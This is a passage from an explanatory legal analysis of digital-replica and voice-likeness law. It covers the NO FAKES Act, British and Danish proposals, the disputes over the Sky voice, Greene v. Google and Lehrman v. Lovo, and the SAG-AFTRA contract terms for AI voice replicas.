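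ArcaMax reported that the committee added a limit for accidental resemblance without objection. It applies only if the resemblance is purely coincidental and the person either is not publicly known or has a voice or appearance without commercial value. A developer that generates a voice from a written description would therefore be safe if it happened to match a stranger's, but would have to rely on withdrawing the voice promptly if it matched a film star's.

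The bill would leave most existing state law in place. It would override state claims over digital replicas in "expressive works", but not claims under statutes or common law that existed on 2 January 2025. California's section 3344, the ELVIS Act, and two California laws on replicas that took effect on 1 January 2025, AB 2602 and AB 1836, would therefore remain in force. States could still pass new laws on sexually explicit and election-related replicas, but would have much less room to legislate on other kinds.

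### The objections about speech, and the bill's status

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, criticized an earlier version of the bill in 2025. It argued that platforms would remove lawful speech to avoid liability, and that automated filters cannot tell a parody from a fraud. It also objected to making developers liable for tools, and to letting a claimant obtain a user's identity through a court clerk's subpoena without a judge's review. The 2026 bill keeps all of these features in some form.

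The sponsors reply that the bill already protects speech. In *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, Senator Blackburn's office pointed to the exclusions based on the First Amendment and to a new counter-notice procedure that lets users contest removals. The bill also sets a penalty of at least $25,000 for each knowingly false complaint. Anyone who fails to consider the exceptions in good faith before complaining is treated as having acted knowingly.

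Both sides can find support in the text, but the EFF has the better argument about incentives. If a comedian posts a satirical video with a replica of a senator's voice and the senator complains, the comedian would probably win in court. But the platform is safe if it removes the video, whereas leaving it up risks a judge deciding that it is not satire. The bill reduces damages for a platform that reasonably believes the material is not a digital replica, but the comedian's video clearly is one. To contest the removal, the comedian must send a notarised statement with their contact details, so they cannot remain anonymous. The platform may then restore the video, but no sooner than 14 days later, when the joke may no longer be topical. The $25,000 penalty should deter some bad complaints, though probably few from wealthy politicians.

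These concerns stopped the bill on the Senate floor, at least temporarily. The Judiciary Committee had advanced it unanimously by voice vote on 18 June, according to Donaldson (2026), a lawyer at Holland & Knight. On 30 September, Blackburn asked the full Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who had voted for the bill in committee, objected. He asked whether it might cover satire from The Onion or the AI-generated images that President Trump shares, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which relied on Politico's reporting. Chris Coons, the bill's lead Democratic sponsor, called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is".

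Cruz's objection blocked a faster route to passage, but the Senate can still take up the bill in the ordinary way. The bill was apparently still pending in early December 2026. Unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Britain and Denmark

English law has no general right to control one's image or voice. A celebrity usually has to rely on passing off, a claim against traders who mislead customers. The racing driver Eddie Irvine won such a case in 2002 against a radio station that had altered a photograph to make him appear to be listening to it. Rihanna won another against Topshop over a T-shirt with her picture, because buyers were likely to think she had approved it. The courts said that selling her picture was not unlawful in itself. A company that used a celebrity's voice without a licence could therefore try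 to argue that it had plainly told every user the celebrity was not involved, a defence that the NO FAKES Act would rule out.

British performers also have rights over recordings of their performances. The law firm Lewis Silkin called the application of these rights to synthetic performances a "grey area", because the relevant section of the copyright statute does not treat synthesising a recording as copying it. The firm suggested data protection law as another route, since people can ask a company to erase data about them. That might force a company to delete voice samples, but it gives a performer much less to sell than a property right would.

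In November 2026 some 5,000 members of Equity, the British performers' union, signed an open letter asking the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, to fill the gap. Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and Olivia Colman were among the signatories, according to The A.V. Club's *British stars unite to protest AI thievery of their likenesses*. The signatories called for everyone to have rights over their personality, "encapsulating voice, mannerisms, movements and likeness", to prevent malicious replicas. Covering mannerisms and movements would take the right well beyond the NO FAKES Act. Guernsey, a self-governing British dependency in the Channel Islands, already has image rights that cover voice and mannerisms. Equity had previously asked Parliament to adopt something similar, as *Actors Act Against AI* reported.

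Denmark has proposed protecting people's faces and voices through its Copyright Act, although neither is an authored work. The draft, as described in January by the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026), would require a person's consent before anyone could make a realistic digital imitation of them available to the public. The protection would not be limited to performers or Danes. It would last until 50 years after the person's death and would in principle exempt caricature, satire, parody and pastiche.

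Denmark's choice of copyright law has a practical purpose. The EU's Digital Services Act sets rules for how online platforms handle illegal content, but largely leaves it to other EU and national laws to define what is illegal. Once Danish law makes an unauthorised imitation illegal, the person imitated has firm legal grounds to demand its removal.

The Danish legislation has run late. The government had expected it to take effect in July 2026, but it was still a draft on 1 June, according to the European Commission IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026). The government introduced a bill in October (Euronews, *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes*, 2026), but it still needed parliament's approval (The News International, *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent*, 2026). On 7 December, Olson discussed the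 "new deepfake regime" in *Denmark’s unique deepfake law* (2026), an article sponsored by his law firm. That phrase suggests progress but does not establish that parliament has passed the bill.

### A chatbot that copies only manner and opinions

Suppose a famous television chef refuses to license a persona, and a company builds a text chatbot based on the chef anyway. The chatbot has no picture or voice, but it imitates the chef's sarcasm, uses the chef's favourite expressions, and gives the chef's known opinions on garlic presses and vegetarians. The chef's legal claim depends largely on whether the company also uses the chef's name.

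| Law | With the chef's name | Without the name, but users recognise the chef |
|---|---|---|
| California, section 3344 | Strong claim | No claim |
| California, common law | Strong claim | Possible claim |
| Tennessee, ELVIS Act | Claim if the name helps to sell the chatbot | Probably no claim |
| NO FAKES Act, if passed | No claim | No claim |
| Britain, passing off | Claim if customers think the chef approved it | The same test, but harder to meet |
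| Denmark, if the bill passes | Probably no claim | Probably no claim |

If the company leaves out the chef's name, the chef's best chance of winning a claim is under California common law. Vanna White's case supports such a claim, since the robot had neither her face nor her voice. A 1983 decision under Michigan law also supports it. The talk show host Johnny Carson stopped a company from renting out "Here's Johnny" portable toilets because the phrase, which introduced him every night, was enough to identify him. A chatbot that used the chef's catchphrase in every answer would be in a similar position.

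The company would reply that people are free to discuss a public figure's opinions and imitate their writing style. That is a good defence for a newspaper parody or a book about the chef's views on cooking. It is weaker for a product that attracts users by doing the chef's job in the chef's manner. Such a product looks more like the animated musicians in *Band Hero*. But *Band Hero* copied the musicians' appearance, and a court might well hesitate to extend the right to a way of writing.

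In Tennessee law, voice means a sound and likeness means an image, so the law offers little protection against a text-only chatbot that doesn't use the person's name. The NO FAKES Act would not apply even if the chatbot used the name, because a chatbot that only types is not a digital replica. It is less clear whether the Danish proposal would apply. An earlier draft referred to imitations of personal characteristics, which might include gestures, but typed text is unlikely to count as a realistic imitation of anyone's body or voice.

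The chef would have a stronger claim in Guernsey, where the law protects mannerisms, and perhaps under the right that Equity wants. Even in Guernsey, "mannerisms" would cover the chef's sarcasm more easily than the views on garlic presses. Copyright protects the wording of the chef's books and columns, but not the opinions in them. The company could therefore lawfully copy much of what makes the persona interesting, as long as it wrote its own sentences and kept the chef's name off the product.

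## Disputes over assistant voices that sound like a known person

A company that cannot license a star's voice can hire someone who sounds like the star. In the 1980s, Ford asked the singer Bette Midler to perform one of her songs in a car commercial, and she declined. Ford's advertising agency got permission to use the song, hired one of Midler's former backing singers, and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), a federal appeals court held that it violates California law to deliberately imitate a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product.

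Tom Waits, who refused on principle to appear in commercials, won a similar case over a radio advertisement for Doritos. The advertising agency found a singer who had performed Waits's songs for years. One agency executive was worried and consulted a lawyer, and another recorded a second version without the imitation, but the manufacturer, Frito-Lay, chose the one that sounded like Waits. In *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992), the same appeals court upheld $375,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages. Frito-Lay argued that the jury might have punished it for copying a musical style, which anyone may do. The court replied that the jury had been asked only about Waits's voice.

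### Proving deliberate imitation by a model

Lawyers still start from these two cases when a model generates the voice, as Weintraub Tobin's *The Sound of a Lawsuit* (2026) does. Some parts of a claim are no harder to prove than before, because an assistant's voice is part of a commercial product and a film star's voice is well known.

Deliberate imitation is much harder to prove. Midler and Waits could each point to a singer whom an agency had hired to imitate them and who could testify about the instructions. An assistant might sound like a star because the developer cloned the star's recordings, chose an actor for the resemblance, hired an actor who happened to sound similar, or generated the voice from a written description. Listeners hear much the same thing in every case. Telling these cases apart requires the company's casting notes, training data and internal messages, which a claimant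 usually sees only after the lawsuit survives the first attempts to dismiss it. If an engineer typed the star's name into a prompt, though, the log would be better evidence than an impersonator's memory.

Speech models also make it harder to distinguish a person's voice from their style. A model learns a speaker's pauses and emphasis along with the sound of the voice, so a jury may have to decide whether it is hearing one person's speech or a manner of speaking common in their profession.

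### Sky and Scarlett Johansson

OpenAI began casting voices for ChatGPT in 2023. The Spokesman-Review's *OpenAI didn't copy Scarlett Johansson's voice for ChatGPT, records show*, a reprint of a Washington Post investigation, describes a casting call for nonunion actors with warm, engaging and charismatic voices who sounded between 25 and 45. The call did not ask for anyone who sounded like Johansson. OpenAI hired the actress for the voice called Sky months before its chief executive, Sam Altman, contacted Johansson.

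Altman first approached Johansson, who had voiced an AI system in the 2013 film *Her*, in September 2023. He told her that her voice would comfort people who were uneasy about the technology, but she declined. OpenAI released Sky and four other voices to paying customers in September and to everyone in November, according to *Scarlett Johansson says she's 'shocked, angered and in disbelief'* (Grantham-Philips, 2024). Sky had been in public use for about eight months when the dispute began.

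On 11 May 2024, Altman asked Johansson, through her agent, to reconsider. Two days later, before the two had spoken, OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o, a new model that could speak with more emotion. In one video the assistant complimented an employee's hoodie, and in another it said that a compliment was making it blush. Altman posted the single word "her" on X that day.

Johansson hired lawyers, who wrote to OpenAI asking how it had made the voice. The Post reports that OpenAI withdrew Sky on 19 May, while Grantham-Philips reports that the company announced on 20 May that it was about to do so. Johansson then said publicly that her closest friends could not tell the voice from hers. Altman answered that OpenAI had never intended Sky to resemble her and apologised for not communicating better.

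The casting evidence makes it very unlikely that OpenAI built Sky from Johansson's films. Post reporters listened to brief recordings of the hired actress's first voice test and found her natural voice identical to Sky's. Her agent said OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or *Her* to the actress. OpenAI chose which documents to hand over, but several people involved in the casting supported its account.

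There is less evidence about what OpenAI's executives intended. Joanne Jang, who led the work on the voices, told the Post that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, made the decisions while Altman was travelling. Murati told NPR that she had not known what Johansson sounded like. *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT*, an NPR report published by Connecticut Public, noted that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether Altman had privately suggested Johansson as an inspiration. The casting records date from 2023, but many people noticed the resemblance only after the 2024 demonstration. Its flirtatious delivery may have reminded them of *Her* as much as the voice did, and OpenAI could have chosen that delivery after Johansson refused.

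Mitch Glazier, head of the Recording Industry Association of America, told the Post that Johansson might have a strong case and compared it to Midler's. But Ford hired its singer after Midler had refused, whereas OpenAI hired the Sky actress before it approached Johansson. Mark Humphrey, an intellectual property lawyer, thought OpenAI would still have to explain why Altman had approached her again two days before the launch. One innocent explanation is that he wanted to add a famous voice to the existing ones.

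Altman's post might have given Johansson a stronger claim than the voice did. A company can cast an actor innocently and later use the resemblance to advertise, and Vanna White's case against Samsung shows that a company can exploit someone's identity without using their voice. Altman could reply that any talking assistant would bring the film to mind. Johansson doesn't appear to have sued, so no court has chosen between these readings.

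### What a voice comparison can prove

At NPR's request, researchers at Arizona State University used several AI models to measure how similar Sky's voice in the May demonstrations was to the voices of about 600 professional actresses. Connecticut Public reported that Johansson's voice was closer to Sky's than were the voices of 98% of the other actresses.

About a dozen of the 600 actresses (2%) had voices at least as close to Sky as Johansson's, so the result is less damning than it sounds. Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell often scored closer than Johansson. If American women's voices varied as much as the actresses' voices, more than two million women would sound as close to Sky as Johansson does. This is only a rough illustration, because actresses aren't a random sample of women. OpenAI's casting call also asked for the qualities that people like in Johansson's voice, which would have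 made a resemblance more likely.

The researchers found that Sky's pitch was slightly higher, Johansson's voice was slightly breathier, and Sky was more expressive than even Johansson's performance in *Her*. But the models estimated the same length of vocal tract (the throat, mouth and nasal passages) for both. Visar Berisha, who led the analysis, concluded that the voices were "similar but likely not identical".

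These results support listeners who thought Sky sounded like Johansson. They are also evidence against the theory that OpenAI cloned her voice, since a good clone should match Johansson better than it matches Hathaway. They can't show why OpenAI picked the voice, because it could have hired the same woman whether it was looking for a Johansson soundalike or a warm voice.

A jury would ask whether people recognised Johansson, not who comes first in such a ranking. Few listeners seem to have thought of Russell, presumably because she, unlike Johansson, had never played an AI that a man falls in love with.

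### David Greene and Google's NotebookLM

Google's NotebookLM turns uploaded documents into a podcast in which two AI hosts discuss them. Journalists and users told David Greene, who presented *Morning Edition* on NPR for nearly a decade, that the male host sounded like him. He sued Google in a California state court on 23 January 2026. In *Complaint*, Greene (2026) makes claims under section 3344 and the common law right of publicity, and for unfair competition and unjust enrichment.

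Google called the allegations baseless. Its spokesman José Castañeda said that the voice "is based on a paid professional actor Google hired", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If that is true, it is a good answer to the charge that Google cloned Greene's voice, but an incomplete one to a charge of imitation, because Ford had also paid a professional.

Greene's technical evidence comes from a company that detects deepfakes. Its software turns each recording into a long list of numbers, called a vector, in such a way that recordings of the same person give similar vectors. It then calculates the cosine similarity of two vectors *a* and *b*:

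cosine similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The top line multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds the results, and the bottom line divides by the vectors' lengths. The answer is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Four models produced scores between 0.53 and 0.61 for Greene and the NotebookLM host. The company described this as 53–60% confidence that Google had trained its model on Greene's voice, and considers anything above 50% relatively high.

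Depending on the model, however, a cosine similarity of 0.6 might be typical of two recordings of one man or of two men who sound alike, so it should not be read as a probability. Interpreting the score would require knowing how Greene scores against himself and against many similar speakers. The company's comparison group for the male host seems to have been four other men from NPR, the closest of whom scored 0.35. The Arizona State study suggests why four is too few. If its researchers had compared Sky with Johansson and four randomly chosen actresses, they would have had about a 92% chance (0.98 to the fourth power) of missing every actress whose voice was closer to Sky's than Johansson's was.

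Greene also relies on what listeners said. A writer for the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, thought the host "sounded eerily like" him. But another review quoted in his complaint describes the podcast as having the "flow and cadence of your typical NPR explainer", which helps Google. Adam Eisgrau of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, has argued that Greene may win if a jury finds that the voice is fully his, but may lose if it hears a generic presenter's delivery. PC Gamer, which quoted Eisgrau, noted that there was no firm proof that Google had trained on Greene's recordings.

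The outcome under California law will probably depend on how Google made the voice:

| How the voice came to resemble Greene's | Section 3344 | Common law |
|---|---|---|
| Google cloned his recordings | Strong claim | Strong claim |
| Google chose or directed an actor to sound like him | Weak claim | Strong claim if his voice is distinctive and widely known |
| Google hired an actor who happened to sound like him | Weak claim | Weak claim |
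| A model trained on many broadcasters, including him, arrived at a similar voice | Unclear | Weak claim unless Google noticed and kept the voice for that reason |

Midler herself lost under section 3344, which does not cover imitations, and won only under the common law.

If Greene wins, the amount he would recover is also uncertain. He wants statutory damages for every podcast generated in the voice. At the statute's minimum of $750 per podcast, a million podcasts would cost Google $750 million, but a Californian whose name appeared on 14,000 certificates received $750 in total. Greene is more likely to recover the fee he could have charged for a licence. His complaint cites Speechify's licences with Gwyneth Paltrow and Snoop Dogg as evidence that a market for voices exists.

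### The fight over which court should hear Greene's case

On 2 March 2026, Google moved the case to federal court. Google (2026) argued that Greene was really complaining about the copying of his recordings, so federal copyright law overrode his state claims. Because copyright law permits imitation, a ruling that it governed the case could have left Greene with very little legal recourse.

Google could quote Greene's complaint in support, since it accused Google of using "stolen copies" to train NotebookLM. But Greene had also alleged that Google made the host sound like him "regardless of the precise technical means used". On 29 April he asked to return the case to the state court.

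Judge Charles Breyer of the US District Court for the Northern District of California agreed on 23 July. In his *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (2026), he reasoned that Greene was suing over what NotebookLM produced, and that the alleged copying was only the means of producing it. Debra Laws had lost her case against Sony because the song she objected to contained part of her recording. NotebookLM, by contrast, generates new speech, and no recording can contain a person's whole voice because the person can always say something else. Google also argued that *Midler* involved a human mimic. Breyer answered that the rule covers imitation in general, and that Greene's claims were like Midler's "but with AI rather than a voice actor".

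Breyer's order will be useful to other performers, but it decided only which court should hear the case. Federal judges have to resolve doubts about that question in favour of the state court, and Breyer did not consider Google's separate argument that Greene had no valid claim. Breyer also warned that the unfair competition claim would fail to the extent that Greene was complaining about the copying itself. Greene can presumably still use copied recordings as evidence that Google meant to imitate him, as long as he does not seek damages for the copying.

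Google then filed a demurrer in the state court, asking the judge to dismiss the case on the ground that Greene would have no right to a remedy even if every fact he alleged were true. The judge rejected it, according to Coats (2026), in *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*, published on 29 October. No court has yet decided whether Google imitated Greene. As the case proceeds, his lawyers should be able to ask for the instructions Google gave its actor and a list of the recordings it used in training, which would be far better evidence than a similarity score.

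### Lehrman and Sage against Lovo

The parties in *Lehrman v. Lovo* did not dispute where the voices came from. Lovo sells software that reads text aloud in synthetic voices. It found Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two voice actors in New York, through Fiverr, a website for hiring freelancers. In 2019 a user who did not give his real name paid Sage $400 to record what he called test scripts for radio advertisements. The actors say he was Lovo's co-founder Tom Lee. In 2020 an anonymous Lovo employee paid Lehrman $1,200 for recordings and promised to use them only for research.

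The actors later heard a podcast whose narrator sounded exactly like Lehrman. They discovered that Lovo was selling a clone of his voice as "Kyle Snow" and a clone of Sage's as "Sally Coleman". Lovo had also played Sage's real and cloned voices side by side in a pitch to investors. When the actors' lawyers complained, Lovo admitted making both characters from the Fiverr recordings but said that it had permission and that hardly anyone bought them.

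The actors sued in May 2024. In July 2025, federal judge Oetken ruled on which of their claims could continue (*Opinion and Order*, 2025). At that stage, he had to assume their factual allegations were true.

| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Continues | The Fiverr messages plausibly formed a contract that limited how Lovo could use the recordings |
| New York Civil Rights Law, sections 50 and 51 | Continues | The law protects a living person's voice against commercial use without consent, and this can include a clone |
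| New York consumer protection law | Continues | The actors alleged enough to support the claim |
| Federal trademark law: false association | Dismissed | The actors' voices were the service they sold and did not act as a brand |
| Federal trademark law: false advertising | Dismissed | Lovo had advertised the voices as clones |
| Copyright | Mostly dismissed | Imitating a voice does not copy a recording |
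| Fraud, conversion, unjust enrichment and unfair competition | Not among the claims that survived | |

One copyright claim survived. It alleged that Lovo had used an original recording in its promotional material without a licence that covered this use, as the law firm Fredrikson explains. Copyright therefore helped with that recording but not with the voice clone.

The contract claim depended on questions the actors asked before delivering anything. Lehrman asked for a guarantee that the scripts would not be used for any other purpose, and the employee gave it. Lovo argued that chat messages from made-up usernames could not be a signed contract. Oetken disagreed because New York law accepts any symbol as a signature if the sender intends to be bound by it.

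The trademark ruling is less obvious. American trademark law can protect a celebrity against a false suggestion that they endorse a product, and Oetken accepted that this protection could in principle cover a voice. He compared the case to one in which the daughters of the baseball player Babe Ruth failed to stop a publisher from using photographs of him in a calendar. The photographs were part of what buyers paid for, and did not indicate who had made the calendar. Lovo's customers were likewise paying for Lehrman's voice.

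Lehrman and Sage did not need to be famous to sue under New York's Civil Rights Law, whereas *Midler* requires an imitated voice to be widely known. Because Lovo admitted using their recordings, the two actors have a stronger position than many celebrities who complain of a soundalike. In *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP*, the law professor Tushnet (2025) found the court's opinion a useful overview of the subject but reserved the right to disagree with some details.

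### Actors who naturally sound like someone famous

The actress who voiced Sky also has a right to control her own voice, and she had licensed it to OpenAI. She told the Post in a statement that the criticism sometimes felt personal because Sky was "just my natural voice", and that people who knew her well had never compared her to Johansson. She has stayed anonymous, and her agent cited concern for her safety. When OpenAI withdrew Sky to satisfy Johansson, it also removed the work of a performer whom nobody had accused of wrongdoing.

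Oetken considered a similar problem in the Lovo case. Trademark law doesn't require intent to imitate, so if Lehrman's voice were a trademark, he could sue a new voice actor who happened to sound very like him simply for working. Oetken did not want actors to be able to sue their "doppelgangers". He contrasted this with Woody Allen's case over a lookalike in an advertisement, which succeeded because the advertiser was trading on Allen's identity, though an actor who merely resembles Allen can still look for work.

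*Midler* protects the newcomer by requiring deliberate imitation, but a company can exploit this requirement. It could ask for a "warm, husky" voice, listen to two hundred auditions, hire the woman who sounds most like the star and never write down the star's name. The star would then have a real grievance but almost no way to prove that the imitation was deliberate. Dropping the requirement would address this, but it would also give famous people a say over the careers of everyone who sounds like them. For a voice like Sky's, that would include about one professional actress in fifty, according to the Arizona State figures.

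The requirement therefore seems worth keeping, provided that courts let claimants see the casting records and treat a company's conduct as evidence of intent. It would count heavily against a company if it had approached the star before casting or invited the comparison in its advertising. An approach after casting, like Altman's, would count for less. A developer that hires an unknown actor can protect itself and the actor by keeping the audition recordings and a record of why it chose that actor, and by leaving the star out of its publicity.

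Most disputes over soundalike voices will probably end before a judge hears them. A developer with five voices can replace one in a day, while a lawsuit by a film star could last years. The NO FAKES Act would give developers another reason to withdraw a disputed voice, because doing so promptly could protect them from liability. The actor who recorded the voice would have no say in the decision unless the contract provided for one.

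## What the SAG-AFTRA agreements require

SAG-AFTRA can win terms that most actors could not get alone. It represents more than 160,000 actors, broadcast journalists, stunt performers and voice artists, according to The Week's *Actors union and studios seal deal amid growing AI concerns* (2026). Since 2023 it has added rules on digital replicas to its contracts for film and television, commercials and video games. The games contract sets a minimum price for characters that generate their dialogue as people play, though the negotiators were not thinking mainly of assistants.

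### Companies outside the agreements

A SAG-AFTRA agreement binds only the employers that have signed it, known as signatories. Film studios sign because they constantly need to hire the union's members, but an AI company that wants one actor's voice has much less reason to sign. In its *FAQs on AI*, written in reply to members about the 2023 film and television contract, the union acknowledged that it "cannot control companies with whom we don't have a bargaining relationship".

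An AI company can choose to negotiate with the union anyway, as Meta did before it launched the voices of five actors. If it doesn't, the performer has to rely on an individual contract and on laws such as California's AB 2602.

SAG-AFTRA also restricts its own members. They may not consent to the use of their digital replicas in work that no union agreement covers, according to the union's summary of the current commercials contract (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). Read literally, this would stop a member from licensing a voice to an AI company that has no agreement with the union. The rule gives SAG-AFTRA some influence over a company that wants a Hollywood star, but none over one that is happy with a nonunion actor. OpenAI asked for nonunion actors in its casting call for ChatGPT's voices.

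### Employment-based and independently created replicas

The 2023 film and television contract, which ended a 118-day strike, introduced two types of replica. An employment-based replica comes from a performer's work on a particular film or series, typically from a scan on set. An independently created replica comes from existing material without the performer's participation, and the producer uses it in a film the performer did not work on.

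An assistant's voice can resemble either type of replica. Meta paid actors to record their voices for Meta AI, so those voices are close to employment-based replicas. A voice cloned from an actor's old interviews would be closer to an independently created replica.

For both types, the producer needs the performer's consent and must give a "reasonably specific description" of the intended use. SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101*, a guide for members, explains further conditions for employment-based replicas. The consent must stand out from the rest of the contract, for example in bold capitals, and the performer must sign or initial it separately. The producer must also give 48 hours' notice before a scan, unless it hires the performer within those 48 hours.

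A producer cannot obtain blanket consent for future projects. If it wants to use the replica in another film, it generally has to ask the actor again when that film comes along. The main exception is a group of films planned together, such as a trilogy, if the producer names each film and describes the use. A studio therefore shouldn't be able to obtain the right to a chatbot of the character when it hires an actor for a film.

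A producer doesn't need consent to use an independently created replica in speech that the First Amendment protects, such as satire or a historical drama.

The pay rules differed more. For an employment-based replica, the producer must estimate in good faith how many days the performer would have worked in person, and pay for those days. In 2023 the contract set no minimum pay for an independently created replica. Performers could refuse any offer, but those who needed the money might accept very little.

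### Three days of acting and one day of a chatbot

Suppose an actor works on a film for the minimum daily rate, and the producer then uses a replica for scenes that would have taken three more days. The Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP) bargains on behalf of the studios. AMPTP's *2026-30 SAG-AFTRA Agreement Wage Tables* (2026) give a day performer's minimum as $1,283 from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2027. The producer therefore owes:

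3 days × $1,283 = $3,849

An actor whose own rate is $5,000 a day would receive $15,000 for the same three days. The producer also contributes to the actor's pension and health plans. If the scenes stay in the film, the actor earns residuals, which are further payments when the film is shown again or released in a new market.

Sometimes the producer owes nothing extra for using a replica because the actor's fee already covers the equivalent days of work. For example, an actor in a major role on an hour-long television episode may have a guarantee of eight days' pay. If they film for three days and the replica is used for the equivalent of another three, the total of six days is within the guarantee.

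This method works for a film because it has a fixed number of scenes, and an experienced producer can estimate how long each would take to shoot. An assistant's output has no fixed length. Suppose 100,000 people each listen to an actor's replica for six minutes a day. The replica would speak for 10,000 hours a day, or 1,250 eight-hour working days. At the minimum rate, the company would owe about $1.6 million a day, or $585 million a year.

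No company would pay that much, and no actor could have done the work. The company could argue just as reasonably that it would never have hired an actor to talk to 100,000 people individually, so the replica replaced no days of work. Or it could count only the day the actor spent recording, and pay $1,283. Under the contract, pay depends on how long the performer would have worked in person, which nobody can sensibly estimate for a product that nobody could perform in person. A monthly fee or a share of the product's revenue would be easier to calculate, and the actor would keep earning money for as long as people used the voice.

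### Replica Studios and Narrativ

The union signed two agreements in 2024 with companies that mainly made voice replicas. The first was with Replica Studios, which cloned actors' voices for video games. Bloomberg Law's *Actors Union Signs First Big Deal for AI in Voice-Over Work* (2024) reported that the deal required consent and guaranteed minimum payments.

According to Game Developer, performers had to be paid for the creation of a voice replica and for its use in developing a game. Replica Studios had to delete the replica when the project or contract ended. It could use performers' recordings to train its general voice models for up to three years, and had to pay for that too.

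In a letter to members, SAG-AFTRA said that these terms equalled or exceeded the AI terms of the film contract "in every respect". This was true of training, which the film contract did not limit. But a time limit on training is harder to comply with than a requirement to delete a single clone, because a model trained on hundreds of voices has no separate file for one actor's contribution. The company might have to retire or retrain the whole model.

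Narrativ, an online platform, lets advertisers hire performers' voice replicas for digital audio ads. For each job, the advertiser must name the product and provide a draft of the ad, which the performer can accept or decline. SAG-AFTRA told members they could set their own prices above the union minimums and rule out categories of advertising. If a performer leaves, Narrativ must delete the replica and the recordings used to make it.

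Narrativ's performers have more control than those under any of the union's other replica terms, because they know exactly what their voices will be used to say. The same arrangement would be impossible for an assistant, because an actor cannot approve an answer before the user asks the question, and approving each answer afterwards would make the user wait.

### The 2025 Commercials Contract

The Commercials Contract, which took effect on 1 April 2025 and runs for three years, defines a digital replica as a computer program that can generate new performances from a performer's voice, image or acting. This definition fits an assistant's cloned voice quite well, but the contract covers a replica's use only in commercials. An insurance company that put an actor's cloned voice in an advert would have to follow the contract. It would need a separate agreement to use the same voice to answer customers'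 questions.

Performers consent in a Digital Replica Rider (a standard form attached to their employment contract) or another signed document. The producer should make reasonable efforts to ask 48 hours in advance. Nudity and anything that could offend a reasonable person need explicit consent.

The contract gives an example of a "reasonably specific description". An actor appears in a commercial for a light yogurt, and the producer wants to use a replica in a later commercial in which the character floats through the house. One sentence telling the actor that the character will float to represent the yogurt's lightness is enough. In the contract's explanation, SAG-AFTRA (2025) compares this with what a performer would learn from a script or storyboard at an audition. The producer may then use the replica in further floating commercials for the same yogurt within a set period, but would have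 to ask again for the character to do anything else.

The minimum pay is one and a half session fees for each commercial made with the replica, unless the performer's existing pay already covers the work. A session fee is what the performer would earn for a session of filming or recording. The producer also pays the usual fees for showing the commercial, but can count one of the session fees towards them. Paying per commercial is better than paying per day of work because the performer earns more when the advertiser makes more commercials, though it still requires someone to be able to count the finished works.

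A performer can ask for a copy of any commercial that uses the replica. The producer can normally keep the replica only during the maximum period of use, generally 24 months, unless the performer agrees to an extension. When that period ends, the producer has to delete every copy of the replica and certify in writing within 90 days that it has done so. These rules would suit a licensed assistant with little change, except that giving the performer a copy of the output would be difficult because it consists of private conversations with users.

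### Games and dialogue generated in real time

Union members ratified the 2025 Interactive Media Agreement, which covers video games, with 95.04% of the vote, according to Comics Beat's *Video game industry actors pass SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*. The agreement runs until 31 October 2028 and includes rules for what it calls Real-Time Generation.

*Last, Best, and Final A.I. Proposal* (2025) is SAG-AFTRA's published copy of the employers' offer of 9 May 2025, made two months before the vote. It defines Real-Time Generation as the live production of spoken dialogue by a performer's voice replica in a game that the public can play. Lines that the developer generates during production and stores in the game do not count. The definition describes characters like the talking Darth Vader in *Fortnite*, over which the union filed a charge in 2025. Meta AI speaking in Judi Dench's voice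 would also fit, except that it is not part of a game.

Developers must tell performers in advance whether they will use a replica in this way. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, a law firm's account of the final text, adds that developers must disclose whether the work involves sensitive material such as profanity or racial slurs. A developer can check a recorded script for such material, but can only describe what it intends for a live character, because players may get the character to swear.

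The minimum pay for real-time use is 7.5 times scale, the union's minimum rate. The union described this as the price of putting a chatbot with a replica's voice in a game, according to GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA board approves agreement with game companies on AI and new contract*. For other voice replicas, the developer pays by the line, and a line averages ten words. Paying by the line would be impractical for a live character. At 150 words a minute, the assistant in the earlier example would speak nine million lines a day.

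A fixed multiple avoids this problem, but a performer could receive the same amount for a character that talks to a thousand people or to ten million. The employers' offer mentioned no time limit on the payment and did not tie the amount to the number of players, so it appears to be a single minimum for each game. If the applicable minimum were, for example, the film rate of $1,283, the performer would get at least $9,623. That might be reasonable for an unknown actor in a small game, but it would be a poor deal for the voice of a popular assistant. Stars can negotiate more than the minimum, and Meta reportedly paid them up to seven figures.

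It is unclear whether an assistant could fall under the games agreement. According to SAG-AFTRA's *Interactive / Video Game Media Agreements*, these agreements cover "interactive or video game programs" whose sequence or presentation the user can alter in real time. A conversation with an assistant arguably fits, because each question changes what comes next. But a general assistant is not much like the games the parties had in mind, and its developer would still have to be a signatory.

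A star's voice on an assistant would often be an independently created replica, because the recordings would not come from work under the games agreement. Mondaq's *SAG-AFTRA's New Video Game Agreement* reports that the parties freely negotiate pay for these replicas. The employers' offer likewise set no minimum, even for real-time dialogue. The definition covers only performers who have worked under a SAG-AFTRA contract within the last three years, so a retired actor could be left out. Mondaq adds that using even some recordings from games could move a replica into the other category, and that the union has not given producers clear guidance on how much they can use before that happens.

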